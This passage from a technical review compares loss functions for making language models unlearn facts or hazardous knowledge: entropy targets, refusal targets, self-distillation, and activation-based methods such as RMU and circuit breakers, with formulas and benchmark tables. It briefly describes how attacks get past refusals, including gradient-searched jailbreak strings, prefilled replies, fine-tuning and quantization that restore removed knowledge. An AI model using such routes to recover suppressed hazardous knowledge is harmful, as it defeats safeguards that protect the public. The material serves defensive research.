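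This partly answers the objection, because training penalises a paraphrase as soon as the paraphrase becomes one of the model's most likely alternatives. The obvious risk is that training would also penalise ordinary words and harmless or even false answers, which are also among those alternatives. The probability then has to move again, to outputs not yet penalised. Entropy and divergence losses avoid this by specifying in advance where the probability should go.

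## The case for training towards a chosen replacement answer

A loss that only penalises the correct answer does not determine what the model will output instead. Many researchers therefore choose the replacement in advance and train the model towards it, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The replacement can be text, such as a refusal, or a probability distribution over the next token.

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *UNDIAL* that training towards a fixed target has a fixed end point, unlike gradient ascent and NPO. A loss that measures the distance to the target is lowest when the model's output matches it, so further training should then change little.

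In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from the biosecurity part of WMDP. A model treated with NPO produced repeated symbols when asked a question in English but still revealed the knowledge when asked the same question in Spanish. A model treated with gradient difference also lost knowledge it should have kept. The researchers attribute these failures to training that doesn't specify which questions it should cover or how the model should respond to them.

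### One question, several targets

Suppose only four tokens can follow the question about the World Health Organization. Three are the years "1948", "1949" and "1945", with logits of 5, 3 and 2 as before. The fourth is "No", the first word of the refusal "No idea", with a logit of 0. The table shows the distribution each kind of training leads towards. The last column gives the initial downward push on the logit of "1948", measured as the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit.

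| Training target | "1948" | "1949" | "1945" | "No" | First push on "1948" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | – |
| Maximum entropy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| All logits equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Top two logits lowered to the original average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| At least 80% of maximum entropy (one possible result) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
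| Refusal, with cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Refusal, with Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Original output with the correct logit lowered by 3 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Random wrong years | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.84 |

A developer can rescale any of these pushes by changing λ, so their absolute size matters less than how they change during training. Finite logits can exactly produce a uniform distribution or a softened copy of the original output, but they can't give "No" a probability of exactly 1. Training towards a refusal therefore never fully reaches its target, although the push fades as the probability approaches 1.

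### Maximum uncertainty

One possible target is total ignorance, with every token equally likely. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution p and the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. KL divergence is the average, under p, of the log ratio between the two:

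KL(p‖u) = sum over tokens of p(v) × log(p(v) / (1/V))

= log V + sum over tokens of p(v) × log p(v)

= log V − H(p)

The second line follows because the probabilities add up to one. H(p) is the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, defined as minus the sum of p(v) × log p(v). log V is constant, so lowering the divergence is the same as raising the entropy. The loss lies between 0 and log V, which is about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In the four-token example, the entropy starts at 0.56 out of a possible 1.39, so the loss starts at 0.83.

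The maximum-entropy loss doesn't use the correct answer, so training lowers whichever token dominates, including one that would begin a paraphrase. The push on the correct token's logit is p × (log p + H), where p is now that token's probability and H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. This push is weak when p is close to 1. With p = 0.999 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it is at most about 0.02, so maximum entropy starts as slowly as most of the bounded penalties.

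Yuan and colleagues tested it on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. They trained the model to forget 20 real people and measured how well it still answered questions about other people. Forget efficacy in the table is one minus the average of several measures of how much of the original answers remains. All the methods except the last used cross-entropy on retained answers as the retain loss.

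| Method | Forget efficacy | Utility on other people | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Refusals | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Refusals with answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Maximum entropy caused the most forgetting and the least damage to general ability. It also remained effective when Yuan and colleagues unlearned TOFU in successive portions, up to 90% of its fictitious authors in total.

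Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, reach the same uniform target by working on the logits directly. Their method, primal-dual unlearning or PDU, minimises

loss = (largest logit − average logit)²

averaged over the tokens of the answer. The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal. They also prove that a small gap between the largest and average logits limits the largest probability. With 128,000 tokens, a gap of 10 caps it at about 0.15 and a gap of 5 at about 0.001.

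Entesari and colleagues prefer this loss because entropy's gradient vanishes near the uniform distribution. Their loss's gradient vanishes there too, but only much closer to uniform. For a small gap d, the gradient on the largest logit is about 2d, compared with about d/V under entropy. The gradient is also very large at the start, when a gap of 20 gives about 40, while under gradient ascent it never exceeds 1. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, call the loss unbounded, while Entesari and colleagues call it bounded. Each description is partly right because the loss has a finite minimum but no maximum.

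PDU limits how far the retain loss may rise, to protect the rest of the model from such a strong push. The weight on the retain loss increases when that loss exceeds the limit and decreases when it does not. After unlearning 10% of TOFU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.73 on general usefulness, up from 0.63 before unlearning. It scored 0.96 on a combined measure of forgetting, compared with 0.69 for a model never trained on the forgotten authors.

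Other researchers have had less success with PDU. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), PDU reduced the same model's usefulness from 0.63 to 0.57 when unlearning 5% of TOFU. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found it the best method on MUSE's news articles, with a composite score of 0.58. But its score fell to 0.005 when they made the forget set four times larger, and to 0.02 after two unlearning requests in a row, so a fixed target evidently does not guarantee stable training.

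### Flattening less than everything

Zhai and colleagues argue that a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary is more than unlearning needs, because only the most likely tokens affect what the model writes. Their loss, for the K tokens that the original model ranked highest, is

loss = (1/K) × sum over those tokens of (logit − c)²

where c is a common value to which training pulls all K logits. They apply it only to the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase. On ordinary words they penalise drift from the original model, and they leave the rest of the phrase alone, on the grounds that a model that cannot begin the phrase will not finish it.

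With K = 1, the model's general usefulness dropped to nearly zero, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to probability moving to synonyms. In the four-token example, lowering only "1948" to the average logit of 2.5 would leave "1949" in first place with a logit of 3. The benefit of raising K levelled off at around 5,000. Zhai and colleagues also compared values of c and found that a value chosen to give a uniform distribution was too strict, while the average of all the model's logits gave the best balance.

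With these settings, Llama 3.1 8B reached a forget quality of 0.92 on 5% of TOFU, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.52 for PDU. Its general usefulness was 0.616, close to the 0.632 of a model never trained on the authors. This is good evidence against a fully uniform target, at least where the aim is to imitate such a model.

BLADE keeps the whole vocabulary but stops before the distribution becomes uniform. Its forget loss for each token position is

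loss = max(0, τ × log V − H)

where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Below the threshold, the gradient is the same as for maximum entropy. Once the entropy reaches τ log V, the loss is zero and so is its gradient. NPO's push only approaches zero, whereas BLADE's disappears entirely, and training moves on to positions where the model is still too certain.

However, high entropy does not guarantee that the answer is gone. With 128,000 tokens and τ = 0.8, the correct token could keep a probability of 0.25 if the rest were spread evenly over the others, so a model that always picks the most likely token would still give the right answer. A developer could rule this out by adding a check on the answer margin. The problem did not appear when BLADE unlearned 10% of TOFU from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Afterwards, the average probability of the original answers was 0.009, and general usefulness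 was 0.59, about the same as for a model never trained on the unlearned authors.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the clamped loss, because BLADE also trains only adapters and repairs retained knowledge before each forgetting step. Like PDU, it constrains the retain loss and raises that loss's weight when the constraint is violated, but it lowers the weight again only slowly. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, the clamp helped less than the constraint did. Removing the clamp reduced the composite score from 0.82 to 0.78, while removing the constraint reduced it to 0.23. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put gradient ascent or PDU's loss into the same framework, the model collapsed, and with NPO's loss it kept almost all of the memorised text. They acknowledge that retraining on the forget set weakens the result.

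### Whether a flat output gives itself away

One objection to high-entropy targets is that a model trained to be maximally uncertain produces noise, whereas a model that never learned a fact still writes fluent sentences. Entesari and colleagues had a language model rate fluency out of 10, and PDU's version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.7, compared with 9.8 for the retrained model. They attribute the difference to incoherent output on the forget set.

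The unnatural output can also show an outsider what was unlearned. Zhai and colleagues ran membership inference tests, which try to separate the forget set from unseen text. A score of 0.5 means the two look alike, and scores near 0 or 1 mean they are easy to tell apart. On a test based on the model's loss, the retrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 and their own method scored 0.14, so their method had made the forgotten text unusually unlikely. On a more elaborate test, PDU scored 0.91, compared with 0.49 for the retrained model.

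This problem also affects methods that don't use flat targets. NPO scored 0.17 on the loss-based test with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.36 for the retrained model. The problem matters mainly for privacy, because a developer who unlearns facts about pathogens has usually said so, and an attacker gains little from confirming it. Incoherent output is still a nuisance for legitimate users, who can't tell whether the model is declining to answer or has malfunctioned.

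### A fixed refusal

A refusal is easier for users to understand. The simplest version pairs each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know" and minimises ordinary cross-entropy. With Llama 3 8B, utility on questions about other people fell to zero. That figure somewhat exaggerates the damage, because utility is a harmonic mean and a single component near zero brings it down to zero. But Yuan and colleagues found that models trained this way refused most questions in the retain set.

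They explain that retained questions closely resemble forgotten ones, so the habit of refusing carries over. An ordinary retain loss keeps the original answers likely but does nothing specific to keep the refusal unlikely. Their answer preservation loss compares the two directly on retained questions:

loss = (1/β) × log(1 + (p(refusal) / p(answer))^β)

The added loss term has a small gradient when the answer is much more likely than the refusal, and the gradient grows as their probabilities get closer. Adding the term raised utility on questions about other people from 0 to 0.53 without reducing forget efficacy.

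Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, change the loss that leads to the refusal. Their method, JensUn, minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution p and the target t, which puts all the probability on the next token of "No idea":

JSD(p, t) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(t‖m), where m = ½(p + t)

The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Because m contains half of each distribution, neither p nor t can be more than twice as large as m for any token. The log ratio inside each KL term is therefore at most log 2, and so is the average of the two terms. If q is the probability of the refusal token, the loss simplifies to

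log 2 + ½ × (q log q − (1 + q) log(1 + q))

which falls from log 2 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1. The upward push on the refusal token's logit is ½ × q × (1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q). The next table compares it with the push from cross-entropy.

| Probability of the refusal token | Push from cross-entropy | Push from Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
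| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

When the model is confident in the correct answer, it gives the refusal token almost no probability. The Jensen-Shannon loss is then close to its maximum, but its gradient is very small. Singh and colleagues regard this as an advantage because their retain loss, which measures divergence from the original model, also starts with no gradient, so the two gradients grow together. Cross-entropy starts with a gradient near its maximum, while the retain loss still has none. In their experiments with cross-entropy, the model's writing deteriorated early and never recovered.

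A flat start could in principle leave training stuck, but this did not happen in the JensUn experiments. Each question was asked in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions and answers in the prompt, and a fact counted as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. On a set of little-known facts, JensUn reduced the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 0% and kept its writing closer to the original model's than other methods did. The paper also reports that little of the knowledge returned when the model was fine-tuned on other topics.

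### How deep a refusal goes

Gu and colleagues found that a refusal can mask knowledge without removing it. This is partly because training on "No idea" teaches the model what to write after the question and after the word "No", but not after the first words of the real answer. The same is true of JensUn, which also conditions on the refusal. Maximum entropy, by contrast, trains on the tokens of the original answer.

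Yuan and colleagues also observed that training on refusals had little effect on the probability of the original answers. *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimization to train Llama 2 7B to prefer refusals to the original answers about 1% of TOFU's authors. Afterward, the tokens of those answers still had an average probability of 0.87 given the preceding words, compared with 0.42 after training with gradient difference. Someone who can write the opening words of the model's reply could probably get the rest of the original answer. Paraphrasing the question does not test for this.

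Liao and colleagues try to make refusals more thorough by adding reasoning. A stronger model writes a short explanation of why each question falls within the forbidden subject, followed by a refusal, and the unlearned model trains on both. They report better forgetting and retention on WMDP than earlier methods. However, they also add a loss based on gradient ascent to make removal more complete, so they evidently do not rely on the refusal alone. A model must also recognise a dangerous subject to explain why it is refusing, which seems hard if it knows nothing about that subject.

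### A softened copy of the model's own output

UNDIAL makes the smallest change to the target. For each token in the forget set, Dong and colleagues take the original model's logits, subtract a fixed amount γ from the logit of the correct token, and apply softmax. They then train the model to match the resulting distribution with cross-entropy. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the target still looks like ordinary language.

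If the correct token originally has probability p, its target probability is

p × e^(−γ) / (1 − p + p × e^(−γ))

In the four-token example, γ = 3 lowers the probability of "1948" from 0.84 to 0.21 and makes "1949" the most likely answer. A token with a probability of 0.999 would drop only to 0.98 with γ = 3, but to 0.04 with γ = 10. The correct answer stays the most likely unless γ exceeds the answer margin, which is large for well-memorised text.

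Dong and colleagues tested this on passages that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo had memorised. The table shows the likelihood of extracting the original text and the MAUVE score, which measures how closely the model's writing resembles human text. The NPO rows are for a weaker and a stronger setting.

| Method | Extraction likelihood (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
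| Before unlearning | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| NPO, weaker | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| NPO, stronger | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

For moderate forgetting, UNDIAL was no better than NPO. When the researchers pushed for more forgetting, NPO ruined the model's writing but UNDIAL did not. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changed very little, as expected from the formula when the target probability is already near zero. On MUSE's news articles, UNDIAL kept the model's score on retained questions above 0.4 through four successive unlearning requests, without using a retain set. These results are some of the clearest support for the argument about end points.

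The method promotes whatever the original model ranked second, so the probability can again move to a paraphrase. A variant that lowers the probability of only nouns and names gave a better trade-off on GPT-Neo. It should also be less prone to this problem, since a paraphrase usually has to contain the same name.

### Wrong, random and newly written answers

A developer can also train the model on specific wrong answers. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that combined gradient ascent with a random mismatch loss, which is the average cross-entropy over a set of random responses unconnected to the question. Used alone, this loss would teach the model to give each response a probability equal to its frequency in the set. If the responses are varied enough, the result resembles maximum entropy over whole answers instead of over tokens, so the output stays fluent.

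The choice of wrong answers can reveal the fact being unlearned. If the correct answer is 1948 and the replacements are always other plausible years, 1948 stands out as the one plausible year the model never gives. Including 1948 in the random draws as often as any other year would prevent this.

Random answers do surprisingly well on simple measures. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline of this kind on Harry Potter passages with the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT. The baseline's gap from a model that never saw the books was 1.40, compared with 1.26 for NPO, where smaller is better. Its perplexity was 15.8, compared with 19.7 for NPO.

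FLAT, their own method, raises a replacement answer and lowers the original at the same time. The name stands for "forget data only loss adjustment", since it needs neither a retain set nor a copy of the original model. They derive it by maximising an f-divergence, a general family of distances between distributions, between the replacement answers and the original ones. For the total variation distance this gives

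loss = ½ tanh(P_original) − ½ tanh(P_replacement)

where each P is the average probability of the answer's tokens. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the loss always stays between −0.38 and 0.38. It behaves much like minimising the probability of the correct answer while maximising that of the replacement. In the four-token example, with "No idea" as the replacement, it has the same target as the other refusal losses.

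On 1% of TOFU, FLAT preserved Llama 2 7B's general usefulness, as did nearly every other method, so this task hardly separates them. On MUSE's news articles, which were harder, the total variation version reduced knowledge of the forgotten articles from 63.9 to 13.6, but also reduced retained knowledge from 55.2 to 31.8. The versions based on KL and Pearson divergence reduced retained knowledge to 0 and 0.2, respectively. A bounded loss with an explicit target can still wipe out a model's other knowledge, so a developer would be unwise to omit a retain set when one is available.

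Wang and colleagues also compared refusals with random ordinary answers as the replacement. With the total variation version and Llama 2 7B, refusals gave better forget quality (0.054 against 0.007), but ordinary answers kept replies to retained questions closer to the originals (0.96 overlap in wording against 0.88). This fits the finding that a model trained to refuse some questions easily starts refusing neighbouring ones.

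*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses replacement answers that are relevant but vague, which avoids both refusals and false statements. When asked how to contact a fictional person, for example, the model should mention "conventional electronic communication channels" but not the email address. A separate language model rewrites each question in several ways, writes the vague answers and checks them for leaks. Training then uses ordinary cross-entropy on these answers, mixed with general text and the retain set.

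One study compared Llama 2 7B trained to give a chosen replacement answer with the same model after NPO. It tested them on TOFU and on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of invented private information. Both methods used a retain loss.

| Benchmark and method | Share forgotten | Share retained | Fluency on forgotten questions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowUnDo, ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.9 |
| KnowUnDo, NPO | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
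| TOFU, ReLearn | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.8 |
| TOFU, NPO | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.3 |

Training towards vague answers preserved much more of the model, but between an eighth and a fifth of the targeted answers did not count as forgotten, which may be too many for a hazardous subject. ReLearn's forgetting held up better than NPO's against small disturbances. Storing the weights in a less precise number format reduced NPO's share of forgotten answers by 18%, and a jailbreak reduced it by 9%, while ReLearn's share rose slightly in both cases.

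Vague answers also partly meet the objection that false answers mislead users. Avoiding false answers is hard, because a model that never learned a fact will often make one up. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the answers of a TOFU model trained without the forgotten authors, and it judged 74% of them to be hallucinations. When asked about one author's parents, the model described a civil engineer as a makeup artist. Any method that successfully imitates such a model will therefore produce false answers, even if its training data contain none.

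Training on false answers could also distort related knowledge. A model trained to believe that the World Health Organization dates from 1949 might start to misdate related events. ReLearn's results suggest that even harmless replacements affect neighbouring knowledge. Xu and colleagues tested retention on TOFU with questions from the training data, and the model retained 98% of the answers. On KnowUnDo they used questions separate from the training data, and the share fell from 98% before unlearning to 74% afterwards.

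## The case for disrupting internal representations

Training towards a replacement answer changes what the model writes, but the model may still be able to use the original knowledge. Some researchers therefore apply the loss earlier, to the activations from which the model computes its output. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, for each token in the text. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds an update computed from each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits.

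Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that training on outputs teaches a model to refuse but leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful outputs. Attackers who get past the refusal can reach those states through many different prompts, so disrupting the states themselves should be more efficient. On this view, a loss on the output may only stop a model from saying that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, while a loss on activations should also stop it from using that date to work out how old the organization was in 2000.

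### RMU and its random target

Li and colleagues first tried a meaningful direction. Their method, CUT, took the activations for "You are a novice at" a hazardous topic, subtracted those for "You are an expert at" it, and pushed activations on hazardous texts along the difference. Its successor, RMU, uses a random direction. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the two terms as

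forget loss = ‖h(x) − c × u‖²

retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the model's activation on text x at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the original model's activation there, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The vector u has length 1 and stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The forget loss moves every hazardous text towards the same point, and the retain loss, multiplied by a weight α, holds harmless texts where they were.

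Dang and colleagues used layer 7 of the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and trained only layers 5 to 7 for 500 steps. The table shows the resulting model's accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLMU is an earlier method based on gradient ascent, and adaptive RMU is a variant that sets the scale automatically.

| Method | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
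|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

RMU reduced accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. CUT had scored 29.3%, 24.9% and 57.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark, so its novice direction had no clear advantage over RMU's random one.

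Dang and colleagues explain why a meaningless target works. If training fully succeeds, every token of every hazardous text has the same activation at layer 7. Later layers receive the text only through these activations, so their output can't depend on which question the user asked. In practice a small error remains, and the logits vary randomly around the values that the later layers would compute from c × u alone. The researchers tested this on 3,260 WMDP questions and found that the highest logit at each step was usually lower after RMU, which suggests that the model was less confident in the tokens it generated.

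The same reasoning explains why RMU resists some jailbreaks. One common attack uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model answer. If the activation hardly depends on the prompt, those gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. Li and colleagues ran this attack on a 34-billion-parameter model with one biosecurity and one cybersecurity prompt. It succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model, but the CUT version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

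This doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a flat gradient makes this kind of search fail whether or not the model still stores the answer. RMU also trains only three layers, so any facts in the MLP blocks of the other layers remain unchanged, and fine-tuning may make them usable again.

### Choosing the scale and the layer

RMU's performance depends heavily on the coefficient c. Dang and colleagues found that a larger c lowered WMDP accuracy faster, but also lowered MMLU accuracy more. With c fixed at 6.5, the method worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr and failed in layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on the forget set started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it. In the later layers they were already longer, and training barely changed them.

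A simple calculation suggests why. The easiest way for a few layers to approach the target is to add c × u to the existing residual stream activation. Suppose that activation is at right angles to u and c × u has length 6.5. If the activation has length 2, the sum points almost entirely along u, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. If it has length 20, the cosine similarity is only 0.31, and the original activation still dominates. To get closer, the layers would have to learn to cancel the original activation, which differs from text to text.

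Adaptive RMU replaces the scale c with β times the length of the original activation on the same text, usually with β = 5. In layers 11 to 31, it reduced average accuracy by 15.6% on biosecurity and 9.6% on cybersecurity compared with RMU. Developers still have to choose β, but they no longer need to search for a new scale at every layer.

The best settings vary by model. In their study of gradient effects on TOFU, Wang and colleagues tried c values of 0, 1 and 5 at three depths of Llama 2 7B and found that a wrong choice could work against unlearning. They settled on layer 21 with c = 2 for that model and layer 9 with c = 4 for the smaller Phi-1.5. Even with these settings, the harm to other knowledge was about as large as the forgetting, much as with gradient ascent.

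RMU also did poorly in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which blended weights from before and after unlearning to restore performance on retained data. When the task was to forget 10% of TOFU, RMU lowered Llama 2 7B's extraction strength on the forget set only from 0.83 to 0.75, while gradient difference lowered it to 0.10. RMU probably does better on WMDP because papers on pathogens look very different from general Wikipedia text, so a few layers can learn to treat the two differently, whereas TOFU's questions about authors to forget and authors to retain are nearly identical. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes RMU for disturbing all features alike, even where wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap.

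### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning c. Their circuit breakers have no target vector and instead push each harmful activation away from its original direction:

forget loss = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖) is the cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The loss therefore starts at 1 and stops at 0, since an activation pointing the opposite way would still carry the original information with its sign reversed. The retain loss is again the distance from the original activation. Training starts with all the weight on the forget loss and gradually shifts it until the two terms count equally.

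The researchers applied this at layers 10 and 20 of chat models, using harmful replies as the forget set. With Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than 1%. The attack most relevant to comparing circuit breakers with refusal training is one that writes the first words of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. It succeeded 84.9% of the time against the model with ordinary refusal training and 3.3% of the time after circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the method does more than teach the model to refuse, although the test measures compliance with harmful requests in general, not loss of particular facts.

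A developer who controls access to the model may not need to change its activations. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read the activations and stop the reply when it detected harmful content. Across five test settings, 6.8% of harmful requests succeeded with the classifier, compared with 3.1% with circuit breakers and 32.6% with the original model. But anyone with the weights could remove the classifier.

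Training with RMU's loss and a fixed random vector of length 1 failed to converge, which fits the finding that RMU fails when activations are longer than its target. Drawing a new random vector at every step worked if all its entries were positive, but not if they were centred on zero. This is probably because positive random vectors point in similar directions. Two vectors with many entries, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so training still has a consistent direction to follow. Vectors centred on zero average out to zero, so they provide no consistent direction.

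### Two ways to lower cosine similarity

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, object that training can lower cosine similarity without removing any of the original activation, by adding a large unrelated vector. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and starts at (2, 0), with the hazardous fact in the first.

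| New activation | Change | Cosine similarity to (2, 0) | Dot product with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | None | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| (2, 20) | Large unrelated vector added | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| (0.2, 0) | Original shrunk to a tenth | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 2) | Original shrunk, small unrelated vector added | 0.10 | 0.4 |

Cosine similarity rewards adding the large vector, which leaves the fact untouched, and gives no credit for shrinking the original to a tenth. The dot product does the reverse. Sondej and Yang therefore minimise

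loss = max(0, h(x)·h₀(x))

One argument for cosine similarity is that it ignores a vector's length. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block reads it, so (2, 20) and (0.2, 2) give the next block the same input. But a large vector stays in the stream, and whatever later blocks add is small beside it. This could disrupt the model's other abilities, and someone who fine-tuned the model to remove the vector would find the original fact intact.

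The two losses also differ in their gradients. At the start of training, the new and original activations are identical, so cosine similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Training can't progress until small random differences separate them. The dot product's gradient with respect to the new activation is the original activation, so it starts at full strength and doesn't shrink as the loss approaches its lower bound of zero.

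Sondej and Yang compared the dot product with cosine similarity on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the dot product disrupted the model much less for the same amount of unlearning. They also saw activations grow longer under cosine similarity, as expected from their objection. Zou and colleagues had already noticed that activations often became much longer after circuit breaking, though their loss didn't require this.

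### Breaking the MLP outputs

The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have added, including grammar and the topic of the conversation. Since models seem to store most factual knowledge in their MLP blocks, Sondej and Yang apply the dot product to each block's output before it joins the stream:

loss = max(0, m(x)·m₀(x)) / (average length of m₀)²

Here m(x) is the MLP block's current output and m₀(x) its original output. The division makes each layer's loss start at about 1. Without it, later layers would dominate the total because their MLP outputs have larger norms. The researchers skip the beginning-of-text token because every text starts with it, so disturbing it would affect harmless texts too. Their retain loss still acts on the residual stream, where it penalises any change on harmless text.

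Targeting layers 6 to 12 of 32 gave the best results and also saves computation, because training needn't run the later layers. Sondej and Yang report that the MLP loss improved the trade-off between unlearning and disruption by 40%. After a fine-tuning attack, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 37.4% with the MLP loss and 43.7% with the circuit-breaker loss.

In both cases they also projected common representations out of the updates, and this step appears to matter more than the choice of loss. Without the projection, circuit breakers left accuracy at 57.2%. The experiment therefore supports using the MLP loss together with projection, but gives little evidence of how the loss would perform alone.

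### Recall and recognition

Sondej and Yang provide the most direct evidence for acting on activations, by comparing losses on activations with losses on the output. For the output, they tried raising cross-entropy, raising entropy, and lowering the correct token's logit until it reached zero. Lowering the logit worked best of the three. It strongly suppressed the model's recall of harmful answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Losses on intermediate activations blocked both recall and recognition.

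The question format probably explains much of this, since the model answers with a letter such as "B". Lowering the logit of "1948" after a sentence about the World Health Organization does not directly affect the logit of "B". Training might lower the logit of "1948" by changing only the last step, in which the model converts stored knowledge into a particular word. A loss on layers 6 to 12 changes the input to every later layer, whatever form the answer takes.

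Sondej and Yang consider recognition much less harmful than recall, but worry that a method that fails to block recognition may fail in other ways too. Their concern seems reasonable, since a user could propose several answers and ask the model to choose. Still, they report the result briefly and for one model, and blocking both recall and recognition doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

### Different objectives for knowledge and toxicity

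Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, return to RMU's random target but replace distances with cosine similarity:

forget loss = 1 − cos(h(x), u)

retain loss = 1 − cos(h(x), h₀(x))

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the scale c, one of RMU's most troublesome settings, is no longer needed. The weight α remains, and its best value varied widely between models. Atil and colleagues therefore adjust it during training with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries values and favours those that lower the total loss. This criterion is odd because, for any given model, the total is lowest when α is smallest, which would leave the knowledge the model should keep unprotected.

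Their cosine losses are also open to Sondej and Yang's objection. Training can satisfy the forget loss by adding a very large multiple of u to the activations, and the retain loss doesn't penalise longer activations either, unlike the retain losses in RMU and circuit breakers.

For toxicity, the tendency to produce abusive language, the cosine version of RMU achieved a reduction of only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues suggest that models represent toxicity across many layers, in directions that change with depth. They trained a linear probe at each chosen layer to separate toxic from harmless text, and then minimised

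forget loss = sum over layers of (h(x)·w)²

where h(x) is the activation at the last token and w is the probe's direction for that layer. The loss is zero when the activation is at right angles to w in every layer. Unlike circuit breakers, it leaves the rest of the activation alone. Using nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network, they reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

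The next table shows their combined score, which multiplies success at unlearning by accuracy on MMLU. The score corrects MMLU accuracy for guessing and, for knowledge, also corrects WMDP accuracy. A model before unlearning scores about 0.3 or more, and a model whose MMLU accuracy falls to chance scores zero.

| Model | Knowledge: untouched | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: adaptive RMU | Knowledge: cosine RMU | Toxicity: untouched | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: multi-layer |
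|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

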